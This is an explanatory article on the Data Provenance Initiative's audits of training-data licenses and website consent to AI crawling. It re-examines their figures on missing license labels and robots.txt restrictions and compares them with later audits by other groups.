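# Auditing the licenses and provenance of AI training data: the Data Provenance Initiative's studies

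## What the Data Provenance Initiative is and what it audits

The Data Provenance Initiative is a volunteer group of machine-learning and legal researchers who trace where AI training data comes from and what terms govern its use. They began in 2023 with an audit of the licenses on 1,858 text datasets. In 2024 they measured how many of about 14,000 websites were restricting the programs that gather text for AI. They use "provenance" to mean the record of a dataset's original sources, creators, successive licenses and later repackaging.

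Both audits start from a practical problem for developers who fine-tune language models, that is, who train an existing model further on a smaller body of chosen examples. These developers rarely use a single dataset. They download a collection, which is a bundle of datasets under one name. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the first audit, counts 450 datasets in the Flan Collection, which researchers at Google released in 2023. Even if a collection's label permits commercial use, a developer can't tell from it whether the people who made the individual datasets permitted it too. If she learns only after training that they did not, the mistake is hard to correct, because training is expensive and largely irreversible.

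Three years after the first audit, it is still hard to learn which data went into a language model and under which license. Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) wrote in *Tiny model, full provenance* that the honest answer, when asked, is "a shrug with a bibliography." Their post on the blog of the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, is about the foundation's own provenance project, so they have some interest in the problem looking serious.

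### From a Wikipedia article to a model

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, is a good example of how the record gets lost. Rajpurkar and colleagues, in *SQuAD* (2016), ranked English Wikipedia articles by PageRank, a measure of how prominent a page is in a web of links, and drew 536 at random from the top 10,000. (Mahari and colleagues give the number as 539.) They split the articles into paragraphs and discarded those shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215. Crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, then wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers in the text. The researchers encouraged them to use their own words, with a reminder on the screen, and disabled copying and pasting. For a paragraph on precipitation, one worker asked what causes it to fall, and the answer is gravity. The dataset consists of more than 100,000 such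 pairs, together with the paragraphs.

SQuAD therefore contains writing by both Wikipedia's contributors and the people who wrote the questions. Copyright automatically gives authors the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt what they write, and they use licenses to let others do some of this. Wikipedia's contributors use a Creative Commons license, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the source (attribution) and release any adaptation on the same terms (share-alike). Mahari and colleagues assume that the makers of a dataset like this hold some copyright in what they added, here the questions, while third parties often own the underlying material.

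Once published, a dataset spreads across hosting platforms, which store or list datasets and show a license label for each. Hugging Face's *SQuAD* card is labeled CC BY-SA 4.0, which fits Wikipedia's terms. Baselight's *Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD)*, a copy that came through another platform, Kaggle, is labeled CC0, a public-domain dedication that lets anyone use the work commercially without asking. The uploader thanks the Stanford researchers but gives no reason for dropping the attribution and share-alike conditions. Ecosyste.ms' *Visually Explore the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, an entry for the GitHub repository behind SQuAD's website, has a third label, MIT. MIT is a software license and the repository's main language is JavaScript, so the label probably covers the website's code and not the questions, though a hurried developer could easily assume it covers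 the questions.

Next, somebody puts the dataset into a collection. The Flan Collection includes SQuAD, rewritten as instructions to a model, along with hundreds of other datasets that have their own conditions. Some of these conditions conflict. For example, two different share-alike licenses can each require that the combined work be released only under that license. Mahari and colleagues cite the Flan Collection as a case of conflicting share-alike terms with no clear way to resolve them. Shayne Longpre, who leads the Initiative, had earlier led the work on that collection. Finally, a developer trains a model on the collection. If she credits anyone, she tends to cite the collection, not the Wikipedia writers and crowd workers whose writing went into SQuAD.

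### Robots.txt, terms of service and licenses

Three kinds of document may limit what people do with data along this path.

Robots.txt applies first, since it concerns the gathering of web text. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages, and robots.txt is a file in which a site's administrator lists the pages that crawlers should not fetch. The administrator can address all crawlers or name a specific one by its user agent. GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training data, and CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive is a source for many training corpora. An administrator can ask OpenAI to stay off the whole site with two short lines, one naming GPTBot and one disallowing the site's top directory. Software can read the file automatically, but the file cannot block a crawler.

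The format dates from the 1990s, and administrators can express very little in it. An administrator who welcomes search engines and academics but objects to commercial AI training cannot state that rule. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consent in Crisis*, the paper on the second audit, that she has to know and list the name of every unwanted crawler. She often doesn't hold the copyright either. Forum posts, for example, generally belong to the users who wrote them.

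Terms of service can express nuance that robots.txt cannot. A website's owner can state in ordinary language what users may do with the content, for instance that they may read it but not republish it or use it to build a competing service. These terms are written for people, and a crawler has no simple way to follow them. Companies that sell access to AI models also write terms. OpenAI's, in the version that Mahari and colleagues quote, forbid customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI." This matters to dataset makers because many of them now produce synthetic data, meaning examples written by an AI model rather than a person. Mahari and colleagues point to WizardCoder, a programming model whose developers licensed it for commercial use although they had trained it on OpenAI output.

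When creators publish a dataset, they choose a license for it, usually a standard one from the MIT, Apache or Creative Commons families. The license applies to anyone who obtains a copy. Software can easily read the license's name (Hugging Face stores SQuAD's as one line of metadata), but the conditions are legal text. Some creators write their own licenses, and a person has to read each one. These custom licenses made up 9.6% of those that Mahari and colleagues recorded.

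For many datasets, nobody can find a license for the data. The Initiative labels these "unspecified", which means neither permission nor prohibition. The creator may have wanted to impose no conditions, or may have stated some that a platform failed to carry over, and a developer who sees an empty license field cannot tell which.

### People, money and the division of labor

The 2023 paper had seventeen authors, including Longpre, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab; Robert Mahari, of MIT and Harvard Law School; and Sara Hooker, of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Others came from universities in the United States and France, from start-ups, and from MLCommons, a nonprofit engineering consortium. Two MIT groups, Human Dynamics and the Center for Constructive Communication, ran the project, according to MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI receives 2024 Infrastructure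 Fund award*. The mix of lawyers and engineers was useful because tracking a dataset back to its first paper and repository takes some knowledge of the field, and sorting what one finds there takes some legal training.

The group grew quickly. In January 2024, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues presented *The Data Provenance Initiative* in a Mozilla Foundation speaker series. By then they counted 40 to 50 or more contributors and planned to cover speech, images and pretraining data, the far larger bodies of text on which developers first train a model.

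*Consent in Crisis* has 49 authors: four team leads (Longpre, Mahari, Ariel Lee and Campbell Lund), eleven top contributors, 26 contributors and eight advisors. A list at the end of the paper shows who did what, and nearly every task has its own lead. Lee led the forecasting and the retrieval of past versions of websites from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Tobin South collected the training corpora. Mahari, Hamidah Oderinwale and Lund designed the scheme for classifying terms of service, while Mahari, Longpre and Jad Kabbara oversaw the annotation and its quality checks. About forty people helped design the annotation of each website's purpose, but only two are listed under legal analysis, Mahari as lead and Luis Villa. Willing annotators seem easier to find than people who can interpret legal clauses, which may matter to anyone planning a similar audit.

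The annotators who labeled the websites were paid $25 to $30 an hour, so the audit needed some funding. In March 2024, Mozilla announced in *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* that the Initiative was one of five projects, out of more than 250 applicants, to receive up to $50,000 each. At the annotators' rates, $50,000 would pay for about 1,700 to 2,000 hours of work.

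The Data Futures Lab, the Mozilla program that made the award, has since stopped operating as a standalone initiative, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy*. MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI* now lists Longpre, Mahari, Kabbara and two others as past members. This does not necessarily mean that the group has dissolved, and its 2025 study still lists the Initiative as an affiliation for five authors. But an audit of licenses and websites goes out of date quickly, and we do not know who would pay to repeat it.

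### From datasets to models

The 2023 audit traced the licenses, sources and creators of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 collections. *Consent in Crisis*, published in 2024, tracked how the robots.txt files and terms of service of websites behind three large training corpora changed from January 2016 to April 2024. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit beyond text at the end of that year. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, late 2025) moved from datasets to models and examined the download history of 851,000 open models, which anyone can download and run. It appears to be the group's latest audit as of December 2026.

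*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, and four of its nine authors worked at the company. Raw download counts are misleading because automated software repeatedly fetches the same old models. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small, little-used model in its routine tests. So the researchers counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads. To estimate real popularity, they also counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. Paid annotators then recorded details such as data sources by hand for 2,875 models, drawn from the 200 most downloaded in each week.

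Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell, first as hobbyists and online communities took up image generators and later as Chinese companies gained ground. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. Downloads are a rough proxy for use, and these cover a single platform. The researchers argue reasonably that no better public record exists.

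The share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Repackaging has also spread from datasets to models. Intermediaries increasingly compress, adapt and re-upload models that others trained, and one of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of recent models. An auditor can trace SQuAD back to its 2016 paper, but has no list of training data to start from for most of the models that people downloaded in 2025.

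### Why a data audit counts as governance

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) named the wider field "technical AI governance" in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They define it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI, where governance means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Such work can identify where someone needs to intervene, inform the choice between interventions, or improve the options by making a rule easier to enforce or obey. They exclude work that aims directly at making AI systems safer or better.

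An audit of training data fits this definition well. It doesn't change any model, but a count of missing licenses can show lawmakers a gap in documentation, and a study of robots.txt can help them judge whether an opt-out rule based on that file would work. The Initiative's public tool, the Data Provenance Explorer, lets developers filter the audited datasets by license, which helps those who already want to comply.

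Reuel and colleagues discuss the 2023 audit, under the heading of tracing data provenance, as an attempt at a problem that remains open. Three members of the Initiative (Hooker, South and Alex Pentland) were among their co-authors, so their assessment is not wholly independent, but it is measured. The audit covers a limited set of datasets, and extending it takes a great deal of labor. To extend coverage, they suggest automated license collection or a standard format for dataset records. They list as an open research question how to keep licenses accurate when people combine datasets from several sources.

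## Auditing dataset licenses

Mahari and colleagues had to look up each dataset by hand to find out which license its creators had given it. They began with 44 collections that experts had picked because developers use them widely, and examined each of the 1,858 datasets in them separately. They left out datasets related to common benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

### The 2023 procedure

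For each dataset, an annotator took five steps:

1. Gather every license that anyone reports for it on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (a site that linked papers to their code and data), in its paper, and in the collection.
2. Look for a license that the creators gave to the data, as opposed to the accompanying code. A license counts if the GitHub repository mentions it in reference to the data, if the creators themselves set the label on Hugging Face, or if the paper or a platform page links to a dataset-specific license that is clearly theirs.
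3. Name the license's type. It may be a standard license, a custom one or a form for requesting permission. If step 2 turned up nothing, the type is "unspecified".
4. Sort the license by whether it limits use to non-commercial or academic purposes, whether it requires attribution, and whether it is share-alike. If a dataset has several licenses, take the strictest answer to each question.
5. Record other facts that a company's lawyers may weigh, such as the original sources, the creators, and how widely others already use the dataset.

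Step 2 probably affects the results most. Suppose a research group puts an MIT license file in its GitHub repository without saying whether it covers the dataset or only the scripts. The annotator doesn't count that file and marks the dataset as unspecified unless they find something clearer elsewhere. Mahari and colleagues acknowledge that some legal teams are content to rely on such a file, so they recorded the GitHub licenses too.

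The Data Provenance Initiative published the records in the Data Provenance Explorer, a web interface and code repository. Developers can filter datasets by license, exclude those that contain text generated by OpenAI's models, and download the rest. They can also see each dataset's languages, tasks, topics, sources and creators. Annotators recorded the licenses by hand, but OpenAI's GPT-4 labeled the topics from a sample of 100 examples per dataset.

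Once a developer has selected datasets, the Explorer can generate a Data Provenance Card, a structured file that lists each dataset's sources, licenses, creators and contents and links to its documentation. Mahari and colleagues compare the card to a bibliography. Older documentation formats, such as datasheets, describe one dataset at length for a human reader, which is impractical for a model trained on hundreds of datasets. Software can search and filter a card, and a developer who merges two collections can append one card to the other.

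### Missing and mistaken labels

After annotators searched by hand, 570 datasets (31%) still had no license for the data. The share with no license listed was much higher on the platforms, at 72% on GitHub, 69% on Hugging Face and 70% on Papers with Code. The annotators were therefore able to find most of the licenses that the platforms lacked.

Mahari and colleagues also report that labels were "too permissive" in 29% of cases on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These figures are easy to misread. Their counts for Hugging Face show why:

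| Auditors' finding | Platform: commercial | Platform: no license | Platform: non-commercial | Platform: academic-only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 176 | 677 | 1 | 2 | 856 |
| No license found | 164 | 395 | 6 | 5 | 570 |
| Non-commercial | 113 | 152 | 80 | 7 | 352 |
| Academic-only | 9 | 65 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 462 | 1,289 | 89 | 18 | 1,858 |

Hugging Face and the auditors agree on 655 datasets (176 + 395 + 80 + 4), or 35%. For another 894 (677 + 152 + 65), Hugging Face lists no license but the auditors found one. For the remaining 309, or 54% of the 569 datasets with a license label on Hugging Face, the label is in a different category from the auditors' finding.

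The 27% is 505 datasets, a count that depends on ranking "no license" as stricter than a commercial license but looser than a non-commercial one. The 505 include 217 datasets for which Hugging Face lists no license but the auditors found a restriction, and 164 that Hugging Face labels commercial although the auditors found no license for the data. Only the remaining 124, or 7% of all the datasets, have a looser license on Hugging Face than the one the auditors found. The equivalent numbers are 58 of 544 on GitHub and 9 of 296 on Papers with Code.

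The ranking is open to dispute. Mahari and colleagues reason that creators who state no license have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as commercially usable, depending on jurisdiction and their tolerance for risk. Anyone who thinks no license means no permission would rank "no license" as the strictest category. On that view, an empty license field is never too permissive, and the Hugging Face total falls from 505 to 299 (16% of the datasets).

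The largest mismatch runs in the opposite direction, with Hugging Face showing no license for 677 datasets whose creators had allowed commercial use. A cautious developer would have avoided data she was free to use. The evidence that platforms lose licenses is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they replace strict licenses with loose ones. Mahari and colleagues suspect that when a platform wrongly shows a commercial license, the uploader has often mistaken the code's license for the data's.

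*A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024) appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2024. Its abstract, like the preprint's, reports omission rates of more than 70% and error rates of more than 50%. By the preprint's counts, only GitHub's omission rate exceeds 70% (Hugging Face is at 69.4% and Papers with Code at 69.9%). The error rate depends on the denominator, which the abstract does not define. Among datasets with a license label, the category is wrong for 54% on Hugging Face, 33% on GitHub and 14% on Papers with Code. If every disagreement counts as an error, including empty fields, the rates are 65%, 57% and 46%, so neither method gives an error rate above 50% on all three platforms.

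### What the design choices do to the numbers

Non-commercial and academic-only licenses covered 61% of the datasets released in 2023, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years. This looks like a sudden turn toward restriction, and Mahari and colleagues warn of trouble for open data if it continues. They also found that the restricted datasets were more varied, covering an average of 3.4 types of task each, versus 1.7 for commercially usable ones.

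Part of the jump comes from Mahari and colleagues' decision to count OpenAI's ban on competing models as a non-commercial license. They acknowledge that the ban is a contract term rather than a license, and that it may not bind people who did not generate the text themselves. About 12% of the audited datasets, or some 220, have annotations from OpenAI's models. The two restricted categories contained 432 datasets, so OpenAI's terms could account for as many as half of them. Datasets of this kind multiplied in 2023, when developers began using commercial models to generate large numbers of training examples.

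Creators also became more likely to state a license of any kind. Before 2022, between 50% and 80% of each year's datasets had none, compared with 12% in 2023. Some of the new restrictions may reflect preferences that earlier creators held but never wrote down.

The sample is also lopsided. Five entries in the paper's table of collections supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets: xP3x (467), Flan (450), two from Tasksource (288 and 229) and CommitPackFT (277). (The table has 38 entries and the paper counts 44 collections, but the entries add up to 1,858 datasets, so some presumably combine several collections.) CommitPackFT covers 278 languages, nearly all of them programming languages, and appears to count each language's code as a dataset. If so, one team's choice of license may be counted 277 times. Dolly 15k, with more than 10 million downloads a month, contributes seven datasets. The xP3x and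 Tasksource entries each had fewer than 1,000 downloads a month but together contribute 984 datasets, although some of those datasets are popular individually.

Mahari and colleagues kept datasets that appear in more than one collection, because each collection's makers may format or filter them differently. This is sensible for someone choosing between collections, but it means that a popular dataset can count several times in estimates of how often licenses are missing. The percentages describe this particular list of datasets and could be quite different if each dataset were weighted by how much developers use it.

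Finally, the licenses are self-reported. If a group scrapes news articles, adds annotations and publishes the result under a license that allows commercial use, the 2023 audit counts the dataset as commercial. The audit's annotators recorded where the text came from but did not check whether its owners had agreed to its use.

### Adding the terms of the sources

In December 2024, Longpre and colleagues took up this last problem in an audit of 3,916 datasets. They expanded the text portion to 108 collections and added 95 speech recognition datasets and 104 video datasets. For each dataset, they recorded the license, as before, and then examined the terms of every source.

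A source counted as restricted if its owner prohibited commercial use, crawling, AI development or use in general. An AI model used as a source also counted as restricted if its provider forbade people to use its output commercially or to build competitors. Sources with no discoverable terms were "unspecified", and those open to broad use were "unrestricted". Each dataset took the strictest label among its sources.

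| Share with a restriction | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dataset's license, by number of datasets | 25.3% | 32.6% | 31.7% |
| In the dataset's license, by tokens or hours | 21.2% | 26.2% | 33.8% |
| In at least one source, by number of datasets | 87.5% | 23.2% | 70.2% |
| In at least one source, by tokens or hours | 99.8% | 78.6% | 99.1% |

The 99.8% figure is the share of text in datasets counted as restricted, not the share whose owners forbid commercial use. For example, if a dataset has 990,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from ChatGPT, OpenAI's terms make the whole dataset restricted under the strictest-source rule. All million tokens then enter the restricted total, even though Wikipedia's license allows commercial use. Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supply more than 1 trillion of the 2.1 trillion text tokens in the audit, which suggests that the restricted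 total includes a lot of openly licensed text.

The rule for assigning licenses to collections greatly changes the measured share of non-commercial text. When Longpre and colleagues counted licenses dataset by dataset, 21.2% of text tokens were non-commercial. When they gave each collection the strictest license of any dataset inside it, the share rose to 96.0%, even though the text and the licenses were the same.

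In speech, a few very large datasets have a similar effect. Only 22 of the 95 speech datasets have a restricted source, but they hold 78.6% of the hours. YouTube is the source of 69% of the speech data, and its terms prohibit third parties from crawling the site. The terms apply even to videos whose makers chose a permissive license, so the audit counts those as restricted too. The paper's summary that over 80% of the content in each medium has source restrictions slightly overstates the share for speech.

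Counting datasets is a better way to measure how often a license is misleading. For 45% of text datasets, the license permits commercial use but at least one source is restricted. A developer who checks only the license will miss these conflicts, though each may concern only a small part of the dataset. Whether the source terms legally bind the developer is a separate question.

### Later audits by other groups

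Other researchers have since examined far more datasets, mostly using software instead of annotators. They confirm that licenses are often missing and that restrictions tend to disappear as people reuse data, but their estimates of how often this happens vary widely.

The evidence on missing licenses is the most consistent. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count in which 74.7% of all Hugging Face datasets had no recognizable license tag, close to the Initiative's 69%. In a much smaller field, *Characterizing Datasets for LLM-based Requirements Engineering* (2025) reports no explicit license for 57.4% of datasets, and for 15 of the 21 published in 2025. The improvement that Mahari and colleagues saw in 2023 has evidently not reached every field.

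Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, automated the tracing. Their AI agent, developed at LG AI Research, searches the web for a dataset's dependencies, meaning whatever it was built from, then for the dependencies of each of those, until it finds no more. They started with the 3,000 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face and 612 from the Initiative's collection. On a test of 216 datasets, the agent scored 81% at identifying dependencies and human lawyers scored 64%. The score is the number of items found in both the answer and the answer key, divided by the number found in either. The agent took 53 seconds and cost $0.29 per dataset, compared with 40 minutes and $207 for a lawyer. This is a large step toward the automated license collection that Reuel and colleagues had called for, though at 81% the agent still misses or invents a fair number of dependencies.

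Of 2,852 datasets whose own licenses seemed to allow commercial use, only 605 (21%) still did after Kim and colleagues traced their dependencies. They too judged each dataset by its strictest dependency. The 2,852 appear to include only datasets with at least one dependency, since the relevant categories in their breakdown of such datasets add up to exactly 2,852. Tracing can't change the result for the 42% of their initial datasets that had no recorded dependencies, so the 21% shouldn't be applied to datasets in general.

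Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced license labels from datasets through models to applications on GitHub. Of 232,270 such chains, 62.3% included at least one item with no declared license. Among chains with a license at every stage, permissive licenses such as MIT remained in place from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each category of restrictive license did so less than 7% of the time. One model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is used by at least 1,656 applications and has an Apache 2.0 label, which allows commercial use. Its developers list 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared license and three have share-alike terms.

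Counting chains gives popular datasets a lot of weight. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the links where a model gained a license that its dataset lacked. ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labeled images, reaches 1,709 applications. This concentration is fairly encouraging, because the creators of a few dozen datasets could clear up much of the uncertainty by stating their terms.

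The choice of rules matters even more when auditors count conflicts between licenses. In an earlier study, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found conflicts in 17.5% of links from datasets to models and 35.5% of links from models to applications. They then checked the same links against two older sets of compatibility rules:

| Rules | Dataset to model | Model to application |
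|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| European Commission's licensing tool | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| Earlier academic study | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Most of the gap in the last column comes from licenses written specially for AI models, which often ban certain uses and require developers to pass the ban on. Permissively licensed applications that use such models make up 84.9% of the model-to-application conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older rules are inadequate because they overlook these licenses. That seems right, but their own figure may be too high, because an application can load a model by name without containing a copy of it, and a programmer who puts an MIT license on her own code has not necessarily relicensed the model.

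In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found at least one license conflict in 52% of the supply chains they examined. They count an MIT-licensed program that uses an Apache-licensed model as a conflict, because the two licenses differ on patents and attribution. Jewitt and colleagues put both licenses in the same permissive category and would not count this as a conflict. Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to the developers, who had confirmed 11 by the time the paper came out.

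A dataset can also have a correct license label but lack the license text. MIT and Apache licenses require anyone who redistributes the work to include that text and existing copyright notices. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked for the text in 1,015 datasets with permissive labels and found it missing from 96.5%. Only 8.1% of the GitHub applications they checked lacked it. Programmers usually put a license file in a GitHub repository, whereas uploaders on Hugging Face usually just fill in a field. Missing text is a less serious problem than a missing license, since the creator's intention is at least clear, but later users don't get the notices they are supposed to pass on.

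Audits that trace data into models can cover only models whose developers disclose their training data. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues found that developers had declared any training datasets for only 136,890 of the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face (7.1%). These developers may be more careful about licenses than the rest, or their violations may simply be easier to detect.

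## Measuring whether websites consent to AI crawling

Unlike most people who publish datasets, most website owners never expected others to train models on their content, and few have published a license that covers this use. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues therefore inferred owners' wishes from their sites' robots.txt files and terms of service.

### How the audit worked

The team chose C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public corpora that developers use for pretraining. All three are filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and the other two include crawls up to 2023.

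Longpre and colleagues took the 2,000 websites that supply the most tokens to each corpus. (A token is a unit of text, about a word or part of one.) The three lists overlap, so this head sample has about 3,950 sites. They also drew 10,000 sites at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three corpora. Every site in the random sample had to be in C4, so none launched after April 2019. They note that this sample may also lean toward better-known sites.

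They then collected monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms from the Wayback Machine, covering January 2016 to April 2024. The archive saves less popular sites less often, so the audit probably missed some changes or dated them too late.

They graded each robots.txt file separately for each crawler, on a seven-step scale:

1. There is no robots.txt file.
2. The file restricts nothing.
3. The file only gives a sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers find their way.
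4. The file gives a sitemap and asks crawlers to slow down.
5. Search results and similar pages are off limits.
6. Particular directories are off limits.
7. The whole site is off limits to that crawler.

Only step 7 of the scale counts as restricted. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) gives the example of Vimeo, which bars GPTBot from its site except for six sections, such as the blog. On a strict reading of the scale, Vimeo is at step 6, so it doesn't count as restricted.

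The audit's main measure, restricted tokens, is the share of a corpus's tokens that come from sites at step 7 for at least one tracked organization: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. A site that blocks only the Internet Archive therefore counts, though its owner may have had no view on AI.

Terms of service took more work. Fourteen paid annotators found the links to each site's terms and recorded its paywalls, advertisements and types of content. They earned $6,972 in total for 14,228 rows of data, which at $25 an hour is about 280 hours, or a little over a minute per row. This seems fast, given that they were told to inspect each site thoroughly, although the team reviewed their work every 100 to 200 annotations.

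OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified the terms on three questions: whether they forbid competing services or redistribution, whether they allow commercial use, and whether they forbid crawling or AI. The team checked 100 pages per question by hand, and GPT-4o scored 0.92, 0.85 and 0.89. These scores are probably somewhat generous, because the researchers had revised their prompts against the same kind of hand-labeled set until GPT-4o reached 85%, and they don't describe a fresh test afterward. The pages also came from the random sample, where only about 16% of sites had restrictive terms, rather than from the large news sites that matter most to the results.

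### What the audit found

The restricted share of tokens in the three corpora rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. In the head sample, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, depending on the corpus. The increase came directly after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended, the name sites can use to refuse to supply content to Google's AI models.

The largest sources differ a great deal from ordinary websites:

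| Share of sites | Top 2,000 by tokens | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fully block at least one tracked crawler | 26.5% | 3.4% |
| Have restrictive terms | 51.2% | 15.7% |
| Are news sites or periodicals | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Have a paywall | 24.6% | 1.6% |

News sites account for much of the rise. By April 2024, they had restricted nearly 45% of their tokens in the head sample, up from 3% a year earlier.

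Websites blocked some companies far more than others. Sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens in C4's head sample. The figures were 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Website administrators probably overlook many lesser-known crawlers.

Anthropic's figure is the same as Common Crawl's, probably because Anthropic's policy was to honor blocks on CCBot too, and the audit counted those blocks toward Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's own crawler, ClaudeBot, appeared only 45 times in the archived files, while "anthropic-ai", a name Anthropic says it doesn't use, appeared 260 times. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or another unrecognized name, Claude-Web, but not ClaudeBot; their administrators presumably thought they had opted out.

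A site's robots.txt also often conflicted with its terms. In C4's head sample, 35.1% of tokens came from sites whose terms forbade crawling but whose robots.txt restricted nothing. (The paper describes these sites as having no robots.txt file, but its own figures show that almost every site in this sample had one.) Another 20.3% came from sites with some restriction in robots.txt and none in their terms. Most of these sites had closed only some of their pages to crawlers, so their robots.txt barely conflicted with their terms.

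Longpre and colleagues also compared the head sample with what people ask chatbots. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens in C4's head sample, but fewer than 1% of queries in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, were about news. More than 30% asked for creative writing. This mismatch is weak evidence that chatbots don't compete with the newspapers they are trained on. WildChat's users came through a technical website and may not be typical. GPT-4o classified the 1,000 sampled conversations, and it was wrong on 18% of those the team checked. A model may also draw on news articles to answer a question that isn't about news. Longpre and colleagues listed the mismatch as a main finding in their July 2024 preprint but moved it to an appendix in the final version, where they warn against reading it as a strong argument for fair use.

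### One corpus, several answers

To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose a corpus has 100 tokens from three websites. Site A supplies 50 tokens and blocks only GPTBot. Site B supplies 30 and forbids scraping in its terms of service, but its robots.txt allows everything. Site C supplies 20 and restricts nothing.

| Measure | Restricted share |
|---|---|
| Tokens from sites that block at least one AI crawler | 50% |
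| Tokens from sites that block Google's AI crawler | 0% |
| Tokens from sites whose terms forbid scraping | 30% |
| Sites that block at least one AI crawler | 1 in 3 |

All four are correct, and a journalist could report any of them as the share of the web that is closed to AI.

404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* made this kind of mistake with the real audit. The article reported that about 5% of the 14,000 websites had changed their robots.txt to block AI scrapers, but the 5% is a share of tokens in the full corpora. Applying the rates for top and random sites to the two samples gives roughly 1,400 websites, or 10%. The article also described "fully restricted" sites as allowing no AI scraping, when they may have blocked just one company.

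The figures for terms of service are larger than those for robots.txt, but they are weaker evidence of a backlash against AI. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4's tokens in April 2024. Crawling restrictions in terms had grown by 26–53% over the previous year, depending on the corpus, so roughly two-thirds to four-fifths were already in place in April 2023. Clauses that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. In C4's head sample, sites whose terms ban crawling without mentioning AI supplied 55.9% of tokens, compared with 3.9% for sites with terms against AI. A general ban on scraping may well cover AI crawlers, but such bans were often written for other purposes.

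The margins of error for terms of service are wide. Longpre and colleagues put the restricted share at 43% ± 15 points for C4, 52% ± 15 for Dolma and 53% ± 30 for RefinedWeb, so the true figure for RefinedWeb could be anywhere from 23% to 83%. The margins for robots.txt are only about two points. The team observed the head sample directly but had to extrapolate from the random sample to the millions of other sites, and a few large sites in the random sample can probably change the estimate substantially.

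Restricted text is still available in older crawls. Anyone can download C4, whose pages date from 2019. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* that Common Crawl applies robots.txt only at the time of crawling, so its older snapshots keep pages from sites that have since opted out. The restricted share therefore estimates what a new crawl would lose if it obeyed every block.

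A developer who wants to honor later opt-outs has to delete the old copies herself. The developers of Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, drop earlier crawls of a page once its owner opts out, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). How much data is lost depends heavily on how sites with no robots.txt on record are treated. By the developers' figures, removing the sites known to have opted out shrinks MINT-1T, a dataset of images and text, by about 2%, while keeping only sites in their robots.txt database would shrink it by about 96%.

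### Testing the forecast

Longpre and colleagues projected their results a year ahead with SARIMA, a standard method that extends a series' past trend and seasonal pattern. They expected the share of restricted tokens to rise by another 2–4 percentage points in the full corpora and 7–11 points in the head sample by April 2025, which implies totals of roughly 7–11% and 27–44%. They caution that the method assumes no major shocks, such as court rulings. There was also little data on the rise, most of which had come in the last nine months of an eight-year series.

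Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on the same corpora. The closest attempt is by Fan and colleagues, who filtered FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. They removed every page that was closed to at least one AI crawler on a list as of January 2025, which cut the tokens by 8%. This is within the forecast range for full corpora, but the corpus is different and the forecast was for three months later.

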